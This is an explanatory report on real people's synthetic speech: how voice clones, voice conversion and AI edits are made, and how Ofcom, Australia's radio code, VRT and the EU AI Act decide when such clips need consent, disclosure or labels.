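# Drawing lines between acceptable and unacceptable synthetic speech by real people

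## What is synthetic speech by a real person, and what can be false about it?

Synthetic speech is audio, with or without video, in which software produces or alters what listeners hear a person say. When the person is real and recognisable, the software usually works from a voice clone, a model or recording that reproduces that person's voice. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), a primer by a speech scientist at the University of Edinburgh, traces the term "voice cloning" to work from around 2012 that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease.

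Two cases involving American mayors show how widely uses of synthetic speech differ. In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters that the city had been advertising hiring events by phoning residents with recordings of his cloned voice in languages including Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls did not disclose that Adams speaks only English or that the recordings were made with AI, the Associated Press (2023) reported. In December 2026 a 23-second clip appeared on a social media page about local crime, with what sounded like Karen Bass, mayor of Los Angeles, making harmful remarks about immigrants, according to MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). Bass called the clip fake and AI-generated in a statement that Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) carried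 the next day.

The word "deepfake" doesn't help much in telling such cases apart. Its plain meaning is realistic AI-made or AI-altered media that could pass as authentic (the EU AI Act's legal definition is wider), but some people also take it to imply wrongdoing. In *Year of elections*, Pamposh Raina, writing as head of a unit in India that checks suspicious clips for the public, holds that AI-made content need not be a deepfake, since it may be harmless and the person shown may have agreed to it. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed a surveillance watchdog in New York, did use the word for Adams's calls, and his remark became the title of Governing's *The mayor is making deepfakes of himself*.

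Broadcasters, the EU, social media platforms and election authorities draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable synthetic speech in different places. Drawing it is hard partly because a clip can be false in several ways, and which ones apply depends on how someone made it.

### How the software works

Text-to-speech cloning needs two inputs, a sample of the person's voice and a written text. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a typical method, used by a downloadable model from the French company Mistral. The software cuts the voice sample into 12.5 frames a second and turns each frame into 37 numerical codes, one for the content of the speech and 36 for its fine acoustic detail. It puts the new text after those codes. A language model, of the kind that writes a chatbot's replies, then continues the sequence frame by frame until it produces an end signal, while a smaller model fills in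 the acoustic detail. A decoder turns the codes into sound. Because the sequence began with the person's voice, the continuation sounds close to it. The text can be anything, and *Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, a company that sells clones, states that clones can say things the speaker never said.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. An actor says the words, and the software swaps the actor's voice for the target's. In the usual pipeline, which *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) describes, the system extracts one representation of who is speaking and another of what they say, replaces the first with the target's, and rebuilds the audio. The separation is never complete because, as King explains, pitch and timing carry both identity and content. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents a system that converts speech in real time into the voice of somebody absent from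 its training data, so a caller can in principle talk live as another person.

A third technique edits a genuine recording, so everything outside the edit can remain the person's real voice. *PartialEdit* (2025) builds a collection of doctored speech for testing detectors by changing a word or two in the transcript, blanking out the matching audio, having a model regenerate it from the new text and the surrounding sound, and pasting the result back into the original. *CosyEdit* (2026) covers the three basic edits of inserting, deleting and substituting words.

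For video, lip-sync editing redraws the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. *VidDub* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that hides the mouth region, uses the new speech to drive the lips, and takes the face, head pose and background from the original footage. Such a system is hard to train because hardly any footage exists of one person saying two different things in otherwise identical shots. If the software learns to reproduce the original video, it learns mouth movements that don't fit the new speech. Whenever the speech was new, Liu and colleagues therefore scored the lips only on how well they matched the sound. On one set of test videos, an automatic measure of that match gave 8.7 to real footage with its own soundtrack, 1.3 to the same footage with replacement speech laid over it, and 10.2 to a slower version of their editor. The edited lips scored higher than the real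 ones, so the measure presumably rewards crisp articulation and is a poor guide to whether anyone would be fooled.

Many makers add synthetic audio to a video without altering the speaker's lips. Raina's unit saw more of these videos than full deepfakes during India's 2024 election. At the other extreme, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adds a cloned voice to a model that generates picture and sound together from a written description, without original footage.

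Voice-preserving translation combines several of these parts. In *PACT* (2026), speech recognition transcribes the original, a large language model translates the transcript, and a speech generator reads the translation in a voice drawn from the original recording. Separate instructions control the delivery. The voice and the ideas come from the speaker, but the wording comes from the translating model.

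### How much recorded speech a clone needs

Cloning a voice requires very little recorded speech. Voxtral works from 3 to 30 seconds of reference audio, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, trained on ten languages, that clones a voice from three seconds of audio and that anyone may download under an open licence. Commercial services ask for somewhat more. OpenAI requires at least five seconds of actual speech for a custom voice in its live voice product and advises a recording of 10 to 60 seconds. ElevenLabs requires at least ten seconds for its instant clone and recommends one to two minutes. It recommends 30 to 180 minutes for its professional clone, which retrains the model on the speaker's voice instead of only using a sample as a reference.

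A longer recording makes the clone sound more like the speaker. ElevenLabs warns that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound like someone else when it expresses strong emotion. King listened to the published samples of VALL-E, a well-known model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio, and found that it could not reproduce Scottish accents. This suggests that a model uses voices from its training data to supply what a short sample lacks.

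One recorded council meeting would usually provide enough of a politician's speech for even the most demanding of these products. The products differ more in their safeguards than in the length of recording they need. OpenAI requires a second recording in which the same speaker reads a set consent statement, and ElevenLabs checks that the person asking is present and taking part. A model running on someone's own computer may not check anything. King also points out that a business with the speaker's permission could generally get a far longer sample. If so, the ability to clone a voice from three seconds of speech matters most to people who have not asked for permission.

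### Four ways a clip can be false

Someone who hears a clip of a mayor speaking assumes that the voice is hers, that the words are hers, that the words convey what she meant, and that she spoke them on the occasion the clip presents. Software can make any one of these assumptions false while the others remain true.

The voice is false if software generated it, however good the likeness, and the words are false if they are not the person's own, whether they came from a translator, a prankster or an editing program.

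A small change in wording can greatly change a sentence's meaning. One edit in *PartialEdit* replaces "included in" with "excluded from", which reverses the meaning but leaves nearly every sound in the sentence intact. *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (2026), a later analysis of the same recordings, therefore sorts edits on separate scales for the operation on the words and the change in meaning. Delivery can also affect meaning. In King's example, a speaker can stress any of the three words in "I like apples". The text doesn't specify which, so the stress comes from the cloning model, and a stress that the person never chose can subtly change what she seems to mean.

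The occasion is the easiest of the four to overlook. In August 2026 Adams's successor as mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, posted a video in Mandarin about free Broadway tickets for high school students. It drew more than 21 million views, and some viewers suspected AI. Mamdani's press secretary replied that it was definitely not AI-made, and a spokesperson explained that the mayor had studied Chinese at school, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *纽约市长爆火普通话视频被质疑是用AI制作的？* (2026). Like Adams's calls, the video addressed the public in Mandarin, publicised a city programme and had the mayor's approval. The doubters wanted to know whether Mamdani had really stood there and said it.

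Of the four, the voice, words and occasion can all be false while the meaning is true. Suppose a mayor says in English that the city will not close a library, and a Spanish version follows in her cloned voice. The voice is false because a model made the sound, the words are false because she used none of them, and the occasion is false because she has never spoken about the library in Spanish. But if the translation is good, a Spanish speaker learns exactly what she told everyone else. Cutting the word "not" from her English recording would make only the meaning false, since the voice and the remaining words are hers and she did speak on that occasion.

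### Six test clips

It is easier to compare rules on a fixed set of cases. Imagine that this mayor records a one-minute statement in English, whose central sentence is "The city will not close the Harbour Street library." The recording is long enough to clone her voice, and other people make use of it. Six clips result:

1. The approved translation: a Spanish version in her cloned voice, which she approved before release.
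2. The unapproved translation: the same Spanish version, which a news outlet made without asking her.
3. The parody: her cloned voice announces that the library will in future lend only to geese.
4. The email reading: her cloned voice reads aloud an email that she really wrote.
5. The "not" edit: her own recording with one word removed, so that the city "will close" the library.
6. The fabricated confession: her cloned voice admits to taking a bribe from a developer who wants the site.

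None of them carries a label to begin with, since whether it should is one of the things to settle.

| Clip | Her voice? | Her words? | Her meaning? | Did she speak them on that occasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved translation | No, cloned | No | Yes, if well translated | No |
| 2. Unapproved translation | No, cloned | No | Yes, if well translated | No |
| 3. Parody | No, cloned | No | No | No |
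| 4. Email reading | No, cloned | Yes | Yes, apart from tone | No |
| 5. "Not" edit | Yes, apart from any smoothing at the cut | Yes, with one missing | No, reversed | Yes, but not that sentence |
| 6. Fabricated confession | No, cloned | No | No | No |

Adams's calls are close to the approved translation. The Bass clip, if it is what Bass says it is, belongs with the fabricated confession.

The table does not separate acceptable clips from unacceptable ones. The two translations have identical rows, and so do the joke about geese and the invented bribe, though almost nobody would treat the joke and the bribe alike. The "not" edit scores best on authenticity and is among the most harmful of the six. Telling these clips apart requires criteria from outside the table, and the rules of broadcasters, legislators and platforms use three candidates. Consent is permission for a stated use of the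 voice or likeness, given by the person depicted or by someone who may act for that person. Deception is leading an audience to a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Materiality is whether a change or a false belief is important enough to count.

### What can follow, and what "acceptable" means

There are also about six ways to deal with a clip. The lightest is to allow it unchanged. The maker can add a machine-readable marking, either a watermark or metadata, that listeners cannot detect. King describes one recent watermark trained to survive compression, added noise and filtering, though he finds it hard to know how widely companies use such markings. The clip can also carry a label, which is a notice people can see or hear saying that the content was artificially made or altered. A platform can remove the clip, often after many people have heard it. A legislature can prohibit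 it and attach a penalty. Or the law can give the person depicted a right to sue, in which case she must decide whether to act and bear much of the expense.

These are not ranked from mild to severe. A rule might require a machine-readable marking on everything a speech generator produces, harmless or not. The mayor might have a claim against the news outlet over a translation that no platform would take down. The audience also learns less from a label than it might seem, because "AI-generated" would appear on both the approved translation and the fabricated confession, without showing which of the four things is false.

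So whether the unapproved translation, for example, is acceptable depends on whether the question is about making it, publishing it without a label, leaving it on a platform, or avoiding a fine or lawsuit. A clip can be acceptable on one of these questions and unacceptable on another. Similarly, a New Yorker could think Mayor Adams was entitled to send his phone calls and still think each should have opened by saying that he does not speak Mandarin.

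## What do broadcast standards ask of a cloned voice?

Britain applies its rules against misleading broadcast audiences, which predate voice cloning, to cloned voices instead of writing new ones. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, addressed the subject in *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, a two-page note dated 3 April 2023 that covers video, images, text and voice produced wholly or partly by AI. Ofcom said it was "confident that the existing rules" would protect audiences. The note lists the parts of the Broadcasting Code that might apply and advises broadcasters to consider whether their compliance processes need changing. It doesn't forbid any use of a cloned voice or require a label. Ofcom reprinted much of the text before the May 2024 elections, but its *Notes to broadcasters*, a list that runs to late May 2026, contains no later note devoted to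 the subject.

Ofcom (2026) calls its approach "broadly technology-neutral" in its AI strategy for 2026/27. It regulates effects on the public and lets broadcasters choose their tools, including AI, without asking permission first.

### What the Code requires

The central duty for factual programmes is Rule 2.2 in Ofcom's *Section two*, which says they "must not materially mislead the audience". A separate section requires "due accuracy" and "due impartiality" in news. Antoniou (2023) explains in *Ofcom guidance to broadcasters on synthetic media* that how much of each is "due" depends on the type of programme and its subject. Two further sections protect the people depicted, one against "unjust or unfair treatment" and the other against unwarranted infringements of privacy. Context and the public interest can justify exceptions.

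Suppose a British station plays the fabricated confession in a news bulletin as if it were real. The report fails on accuracy because it leads listeners to believe that the mayor took a bribe. The mayor can also complain of unfair treatment. *Election programming*, Ofcom's note for the 2024 elections, confirms that politicians may do so whether or not they appeared in the programme, so she can complain even though only a fake of her voice was broadcast.

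She approved the translation, so she has no grounds to complain about it. But a television profile that used the Spanish clip to show how well she speaks Spanish would mislead viewers, even if she approved of that use.

Because the duties don't mention AI, they also cover fakery made without it. In November 2025 the BBC apologised to Donald Trump for how a documentary had spliced footage of his speech of 6 January 2021, but refused to pay compensation, according to Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025). The edit was misleading even though the footage was genuine. The "not" edit has the same fault, and it makes no difference to a listener whether an AI model or an ordinary audio editor removed the word.

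### How Ofcom judges a complaint

All of this happens after the programme has gone out. Ofcom describes itself as "a post-broadcast regulator" in *Election programming in the election period for the by-elections* (2026). Even with party election broadcasts, which are partisan and high-stakes, Ofcom does not approve, edit or ban anything beforehand. The broadcaster decides what to air and is responsible for it.

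Viewers can complain directly to Ofcom, the regulator, about most broadcasters, but they must normally complain to the BBC first about its programmes and wait for its final decision. Ofcom groups complaints about the same programme into a case and checks whether they raise a potentially substantive issue under the Code. If it suspects a breach, it investigates, and it publishes its decisions in a fortnightly bulletin. In its *Section 2 Guidance Notes* (2017), Ofcom commits to deciding each case on its own facts, so a broadcaster can't look up in advance whether a particular use of a cloned voice is allowed.

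Ofcom's decision of 17 October 2025 on the BBC documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone* shows how the regulator reasons, though the case did not involve synthetic speech. The film did not tell viewers that its narrator, a 13-year-old boy, was the son of the deputy agriculture minister in the Hamas-run government. The BBC took the film off its online service five days after broadcast, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says BBC's Gaza documentary broke broadcasting rules* (2025), and in July the BBC's own investigation found that it had breached the broadcaster's editorial guidelines on accuracy. Ofcom then considered 20 complaints that had already been through the BBC's process.

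In *BBC's Panorama documentary "Gaza"*, a legal summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wilkins (2025) explains that Ofcom considered whether leaving out the father's position made the programme misleading, and whether the omission harmed audiences or could have. Ofcom found the programme misleading because viewers lacked information that "may have been highly relevant to their assessment of the narrator" (Ofcom, 2025). It also found that the failure could erode the high level of trust that audiences place in a BBC factual programme about the war. Some complaints also concerned the translation of what people in the film said, but Ofcom based its finding of a breach on the omission.

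A broadcaster can be held responsible for misleading material even if nobody intended to mislead. The production company, HOYO Films, knew about the father and didn't tell the BBC, though Wilkins reports that Ofcom did not think HOYO had deliberately misled the BBC. Ofcom still held the BBC responsible because it had editorial responsibility for the film and should have checked more rigorously. As a sanction, Ofcom directed the BBC to broadcast a statement of the findings on BBC2 at 21:00 on 17 November 2025, the same channel and time at which the film had aired on 17 February (*Decision*, 2025).

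Two parts of this reasoning apply to cloned voices. A programme can mislead viewers by leaving something out, even if it says nothing false. Concealing a fact about who is speaking can be enough to mislead them, if that fact affects how much they should trust what they hear. A documentary that secretly used a clone of a witness's voice to read a producer's script would be hard to defend on either count.

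An undisclosed clone doesn't necessarily break the rule. If a news report used the mayor's cloned voice for an accurate Spanish version of her library statement, viewers deciding whether to believe the library will stay open would lose little by not knowing that she never spoke the Spanish words. Ofcom might still disagree, perhaps because viewers who later found out would trust the channel less. Its 2023 note contains no worked example that settles the point.

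### Australia's rule for synthetic hosts

Australia, by contrast, has a rule about the voice itself. The Commercial Radio Code of Practice 2026, which took effect on 1 July, requires stations to tell their audience when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast. The industry body CRA developed the code, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), registered it. In *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026), ACMA describes it as the country's first broadcasting code with AI transparency provisions.

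The new code followed a case in which CADA, a Sydney station, used an AI-generated voice called Thy to host a weekday show without telling listeners. No rule then required it to tell them. Under the new code, CADA could still use Thy. ACMA's chief AI officer, Samantha Yorke, told an interviewer that "we're not saying you can't do that", only that stations must disclose it.

A synthetic host triggers the disclosure rule, whether or not anyone holds a false belief about a real person. Thy's listeners may have thought they were hearing a human, but the rule would apply even if all of them had guessed otherwise. None of the six test clips triggers it, because the mayor isn't hosting anything. If a human newsreader introduced the fabricated confession, the station wouldn't have to disclose anything under the AI provision. Other parts of the code would have to cover it, such as the obligation to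 correct errors in news.

One advantage of this narrowness is that a station can settle the question before going on air, because it knows whether its presenter is synthetic. Under Ofcom's test, the station has to guess what listeners will think.

The disclosure duty is light, though. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* that stations can air the disclosure during an episode or post it only on their website or social media, where someone listening in a car will probably never see it. The rule exempts advertisements, weather and traffic reports, and anything on streaming services. Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, called it "not close to good enough" and argued that people should know whenever the voice isn't human. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, also wants stations to extend the safeguards to on-demand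 streaming, and warned in ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) that new regulation may follow if they don't.

ACMA, the regulator, punishes breaches in stages. It handles unresolved complaints and may add conditions to the licence of a station that ignores a code. ACMA's *New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees* (2026) describes a case under a different part of the radio code, the decency provision. After repeated breaches, ACMA imposed five years of additional conditions on the companies that broadcast the show. If they break those conditions, they face civil penalties or the suspension of a licence, among other measures. On that pattern, a station that once forgot to disclose a synthetic newsreader would face a fine only if it kept breaching the code and then broke the extra conditions on its licence.

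### A broadcaster's own label

VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster in Belgium, combines the two triggers, the use of AI and the risk of a false belief. Since April 2026 it has labelled images and audio when AI has created or altered people, objects or events in a way that "could cause confusion about what is real", as VRT (2026) announced. The commercial broadcasters Play and VTM agreed to introduce the label too, aiming for full alignment by August. VRT chose to start before the EU's AI law had fully come into force.

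VRT's rule and Ofcom's would treat some clips differently. VRT would probably label the approved translation, since viewers could easily think the mayor had recorded it in Spanish, while under Ofcom's rule a broadcaster could probably air it without comment. The results are reversed for the "not" edit. If a producer made the cut by hand, VRT's label wouldn't apply, but the broadcast would still mislead people about the library. A label also wouldn't make the fabricated confession acceptable in a news bulletin. Viewers would know that AI was involved, but some might still conclude that the mayor took the money.

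In June 2026 the European Broadcasting Union and a coalition of private broadcasters and advertising sales houses warned the European Commission that its draft guidelines on the AI Act defined "deepfake" too broadly and would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media (EBU, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*, 2026). Broadcasters have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but VRT's label depends on its staff deciding whether viewers might be confused, and a broad legal definition would take that decision away from them.

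### What an upload site or a voice generator lacks

Ofcom's AI strategy reports that entrepreneurs, traditional studios and production houses built around AI told the regulator about several risks of synthetic media, including misuse, lower trust in content (especially news), and difficulties with compliance and safeguarding in live programmes. Live programmes look the most vulnerable, because a caller using real-time voice conversion software could impersonate a mayor on a phone-in, and the producer would have seconds to decide whether the call was genuine. The strategy proposes more research and possibly standards later, but no new rule. The government's *Ofcom growth goals 2026 to 2027* include a review of broadcasting regulation that prioritises removing outdated rules.

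The British system can rely on such general rules because it deals with a small number of known organisations. Licensed broadcasters can be identified, contacted and penalised, and so can the BBC, though it operates under its own arrangements. Ofcom also regulates online services under the separate Online Safety Act, but the Broadcasting Code doesn't cover what users post on an upload site. The clip that Karen Bass called a fake appeared on a social media page about local crime, and a regulator is unlikely to order such a page to publish a statement of findings at a set time.

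An upload site also lacks an editor. The BBC had to answer for a fact that only its contractor knew, which gives every broadcaster a reason to question contractors closely. On an upload site, users decide what to publish, and software does most of any checking. According to Ofcom's strategy, AI agents are already in use to scan users' posts and flag or remove them. Ofcom warns that these agents may restrict lawful content by applying rules too broadly, and that a site may struggle to explain why it removed a post. The agents can do some of an editor's checking but can't be held responsible for what is published, so a rule for upload sites has to specify when the company is responsible.

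Ofcom could ask what viewers of a BBC2 documentary would assume about its narrator because the channel, time slot and type of programme were all fixed. When Channel 4 showed a satirical deepfake of the Queen's Christmas message, 354 people complained, according to GoodTo's *Ofcom responds to hundreds of complaints*. They knew who had broadcast it and where to complain, but someone who sees a twenty-second clip of it on a phone, without the channel's name or the surrounding jokes, may not.

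An upload site can copy only one feature of broadcast regulation, judging material after publication, and the main difficulty is speed. Ofcom took eight months to reach its finding on the Gaza film. That delay is tolerable when the broadcaster will still be there to read out the result, but much less so when a clip has had its effect within a weekend. Ofcom has promised quick decisions on synthetic footage during election periods and may treat breaches as serious, but it relies on someone being there to respond, and tells broadcasters to be ready to do so "on short timescales".

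The company that runs a voice generator has even less information. It receives a voice sample and a text before anyone hears the result, so nobody can yet say whether the audience will be misled. The company can treat every output as synthetic, which is all that a trigger like Australia's requires, and it can check whether the speaker agreed. But it usually can't tell whether a sentence about closing the library is for a radio play or a news bulletin.

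## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act divides the duty to disclose synthetic speech between the company that supplies a voice generator (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it professionally (the "deployer"). Article 50(2) requires the provider to mark its output in a machine-readable form, since it knows that its software made the voice, though it may not know what a clip is for. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to tell people when the result is a deepfake, since it knows what it is publishing and roughly who will hear it. A company that builds a voice generator and publishes deepfakes made with it must do both.

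The Act sets out each duty in only a few lines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives more detail in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July with the full text in an *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best indication so far of how regulators will read it.

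### What the supplier must do

The marking duty covers nearly everything a voice generator produces, regardless of whether the speaker agreed or anyone could be fooled. The Commission's examples of output that needs a mark include realistic speech in a specific person's voice. The main exception is for systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material they receive. For example, audio doesn't need a mark just because software reduced its background noise. Some assistive voices for disabled people are exempt too. The editing exception doesn't cover changes to the meaning, so if someone uses an AI editor to remove the "not" from the mayor's sentence, the file needs a mark.

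Providers must also offer people who may come across the output a way to detect the marks. The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Effective means that the provider can detect its own marks and people can use them to recognise synthetic content. Reliable means that detection is accurate in ordinary conditions, and robust means that it stays accurate after someone has altered the file or deliberately attacked the mark. Interoperable means that detection works across different companies' systems.

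*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by independent experts, sets out technical measures for meeting those four requirements. The experts concluded that no single technique yet meets all four for audio, so a company that follows the Code normally uses two. It attaches digitally signed metadata to the file, recording that AI made or altered the content, and hides a watermark in the sound itself, where it is harder to remove. The company also provides a detector, usually free of charge.

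Under the Code, each company's detector only has to recognise that company's own output. A journalist who runs the fabricated confession through one and gets a negative result learns only that the company's system probably didn't make it. Other tools look for traces of synthesis in files that have lost their marks, but when the Code came out, its drafters did not consider these tools mature enough to satisfy the Act.

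Open-source models are a weak point in the marking rules. Article 50 covers open-source voice generators like any others, but it doesn't cover a model that isn't a complete system. The Commission only encourages the makers of such models to build in marking. A company that turns the model into a product becomes a provider and has to add the marks, but someone who runs the model at home to fake a mayor's confession may produce an unmarked file.

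### Who has to label, and who checks

The labelling duty applies to companies, public authorities and individuals who use AI professionally, but not to people engaged in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission interprets this exclusion broadly, and its examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

The fabricated confession could easily fall into this category. If a resident with a grudge makes the clip in their spare time and posts it, the AI Act doesn't require them to label it. The software's supplier must still mark the output, and the resident may have broken other laws. A political consultant who makes the same clip for a client must label it.

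The Commission treats any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional rather than private. If a European version of the local crime page that carried the Bass clip earned a steady income, its owner would have to label any deepfakes he made for it. But a page, broadcaster or platform that only passes on somebody else's fake isn't a deployer, because it didn't decide to use AI to make the fake. The Commission strongly encourages such intermediaries to keep marks and labels in place, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

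The EU AI Act applies to a deployer outside the EU if it expects people in the EU to see or hear its AI system's output. Posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to show that expectation.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Deployers got no extra time, but they don't have to label deepfakes they made before August.

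Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000, while a large company with a turnover of €1 billion faces up to €30 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which work within the EU's system for policing products, do most of the enforcing. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible only for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor deals with the EU's own institutions. National authorities can act on their own initiative or after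 a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including the mayor if her voice is cloned without a label, or a listener who believed the clone.

### What counts as a deepfake

EU law sets two conditions for calling AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video a deepfake. The content must resemble a person, thing, place, organisation or event that is "existing", and it must be able to fool somebody into taking it for "authentic or truthful".

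The definition covers only content that AI made or altered, so it doesn't cover a "not" edit that a producer makes with ordinary editing software. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mentions prominent markings on realistic manipulated content made with any tool, but only as one of the measures that the largest platforms may take against systemic risks.

Resemblance must be "appreciable", which the Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity between the content and the subject, including any of the subject's recognisable features. A perfect copy isn't necessary. A voice can be enough, because the Commission counts someone's voice, behaviour and performances as part of the person. The deployer must make the comparison objectively, so a publisher couldn't leave a clone of a mayor's voice unlabelled because the accent is slightly wrong if people in her city would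 still recognise her.

The Commission interprets "existing" very broadly. The subject only has to be someone or something that could plausibly exist, so the voice of an invented newsreader can be a deepfake. An EU radio station with a synthetic host like Sydney's Thy would probably need a label if listeners could mistake the voice for a human's. Content falls outside the definition if it is unrealistic and couldn't mislead anyone, such as an elephant driving a car, or mice in an advertisement arguing about cheese in human language. This broad interpretation hardly matters for synthetic speech by real people, because they meet even a narrow definition of "existing".

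Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, including in how it was made, and truthful if its facts are right. A clone that reads accurate news is truthful but not authentic, and that can be enough to make it a deepfake. Of the four ways a clip can be false, a false voice or a false occasion makes it inauthentic even if its meaning is accurate.

Intent is irrelevant to whether a voice clone counts as a deepfake. A newspaper may believe that everyone will recognise its clone as a clone, but it has still published a deepfake if the clone would fool part of the audience it should have foreseen.

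When deployers judge whether a clip is a deepfake, the Commission says they must consider everyone who is reasonably likely to come across it. If that includes children, elderly people or people who know little about AI, it may be enough that the clip would mislead them. On the open internet, a clip of the mayor's synthetic voice could therefore be a deepfake even if nine in ten listeners would notice that the voice is synthetic. This test is stricter than the one for Article 50(1), which separately requires chatbots to identify themselves unless it is obvious that they are machines. For chatbots, the Commission asks what would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, a standard it rejects for deepfakes.

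The test is easier to pass when the audience is restricted. A company that puts a clip in a corporate newsletter or a subscribers-only part of its website needn't assume that the general public will hear it. It also doesn't have to plan for people who receive the clip because someone else spread it beyond the audience the company could foresee.

Context can also keep content from falsely appearing authentic. Cinema audiences don't expect a background scene to be authentic, so standard special effects don't normally turn a film into a deepfake, though a digital replica of a dead actor probably does. Likewise, a replicated voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, game or animation isn't a deepfake if nobody is deceived about who is narrating.

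The Commission's other voice examples show how strict the definition of a deepfake is for real people. It covers a recording in which clones of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discuss the news with a cloned guest. The presenters may well have agreed to it, and nothing in the example suggests that the news is wrong, but the conversation never took place. The definition also covers a video of a realistic synthetic chief executive congratulating employees on their work and the company's results, even though the results could be correct and the real chief executive could have approved every word.

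Using AI to even out the volume of a radio broadcast, reduce noise or compress the sound doesn't create a deepfake, as long as it changes neither the speakers' words nor "their way of speaking". Software that made the mayor's hesitant answer sound confident would keep her words but change her way of speaking, so the producer couldn't rely on the radio example to avoid a label.

### What an audio label sounds like

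A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden marks, because listeners would need a tool to find them. The deployer must give people clear and distinguishable information by the time they first encounter the deepfake. For audio without a picture, the Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues specifies a short spoken disclaimer at the start, in plain language, telling listeners that the audio is artificial. Where appropriate, the deployer repeats the disclaimer at regular intervals, since some people tune in late and others cut fragments out of longer recordings. At a minimum, they should repeat it after interruptions such as advertisements. If the listener has a screen, on a phone or in a car, the deployer also adds a visible label.

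For video, the label is a visible icon built around the letters "AI", which a spoken notice can accompany but not replace. Makers of audio may use a distinctive tone instead of words, but only if they teach the public what it means. A task force under the Code is to work on a common sound for the EU.

These instructions are stricter than Australia's radio rule, which lets a station disclose its synthetic host only on its website. Under the Commission's guidelines, information that people can easily miss, such as a notice in the terms of use, doesn't count as clear.

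The Code lets signatories give the spoken disclaimer in either the language of the content or English, so a Polish pensioner could hear an English warning she doesn't understand, followed by the cloned voice of a Polish minister. Signatories must also take account of their audience's language skills, which ought to prevent this, but requiring the disclaimer to match the language of the clip would have been simpler.

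The Code also encourages, but does not require, deployers to state what AI has changed. A label such as "her own words, read by a synthetic voice" would be much more useful than "AI".

The Code as a whole is also voluntary, but companies have good reasons to sign it. The experts published it on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). For companies that sign, authorities will focus on whether they follow the Code and may reduce a fine in light of their efforts. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the law, even for signatories.

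By 18 November, the European Commission had counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. The signatories to the marking section include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, which makes the Voxtral voice model. Resemble.ai, a voice-cloning company, signed both sections. The signatories to the labelling section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

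### The dispute over too many labels

The European Broadcasting Union and its commercial allies warned about over-labelling in response to a draft of the guidelines. The Commission had invited comments on that draft between 8 May and 3 June (European Commission, *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act*, 2026).

The Act's treatment of text gives the broadcasters a good argument. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act has no equivalent exemption for sound or pictures. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label once its editor has checked it, but a recording of the same checked article read by a clone of its podcast presenter's voice needs one. This difference comes from the Act itself, so the Commission could not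 have removed it by writing different guidelines.

Labels may also end up on the wrong content. Responsible organisations will label accurate material, while private individuals who make malicious fakes have no duty to label them, and many professional forgers will ignore their duty to do so. Audiences could get used to seeing labels on harmless content and start to assume that a clip without one is real.

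The Commission says it reads the rules broadly because they are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, fraud and manipulation on a large scale. It argues that invented but plausible subjects can be a major source of deception, and that children, elderly people and those who know little about AI may be easier to mislead. It also wants people to know where content comes from so that they can make informed decisions. Bontcheva and colleagues add that a label is meant to show only that AI played a part in the content, not whether the content is trustworthy. On that view, labelling an accurate podcast doesn't imply criticism of it, though many listeners may think it does.

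The final guidelines let broadcasters take context and audience expectations into account, and don't require them to label insignificant changes such as colour correction or the removal of a passer-by from the background. But broadcasters must make these judgements themselves, case by case, and a wrong one can lead to a fine, so a cautious legal department will probably label whenever it has doubts.

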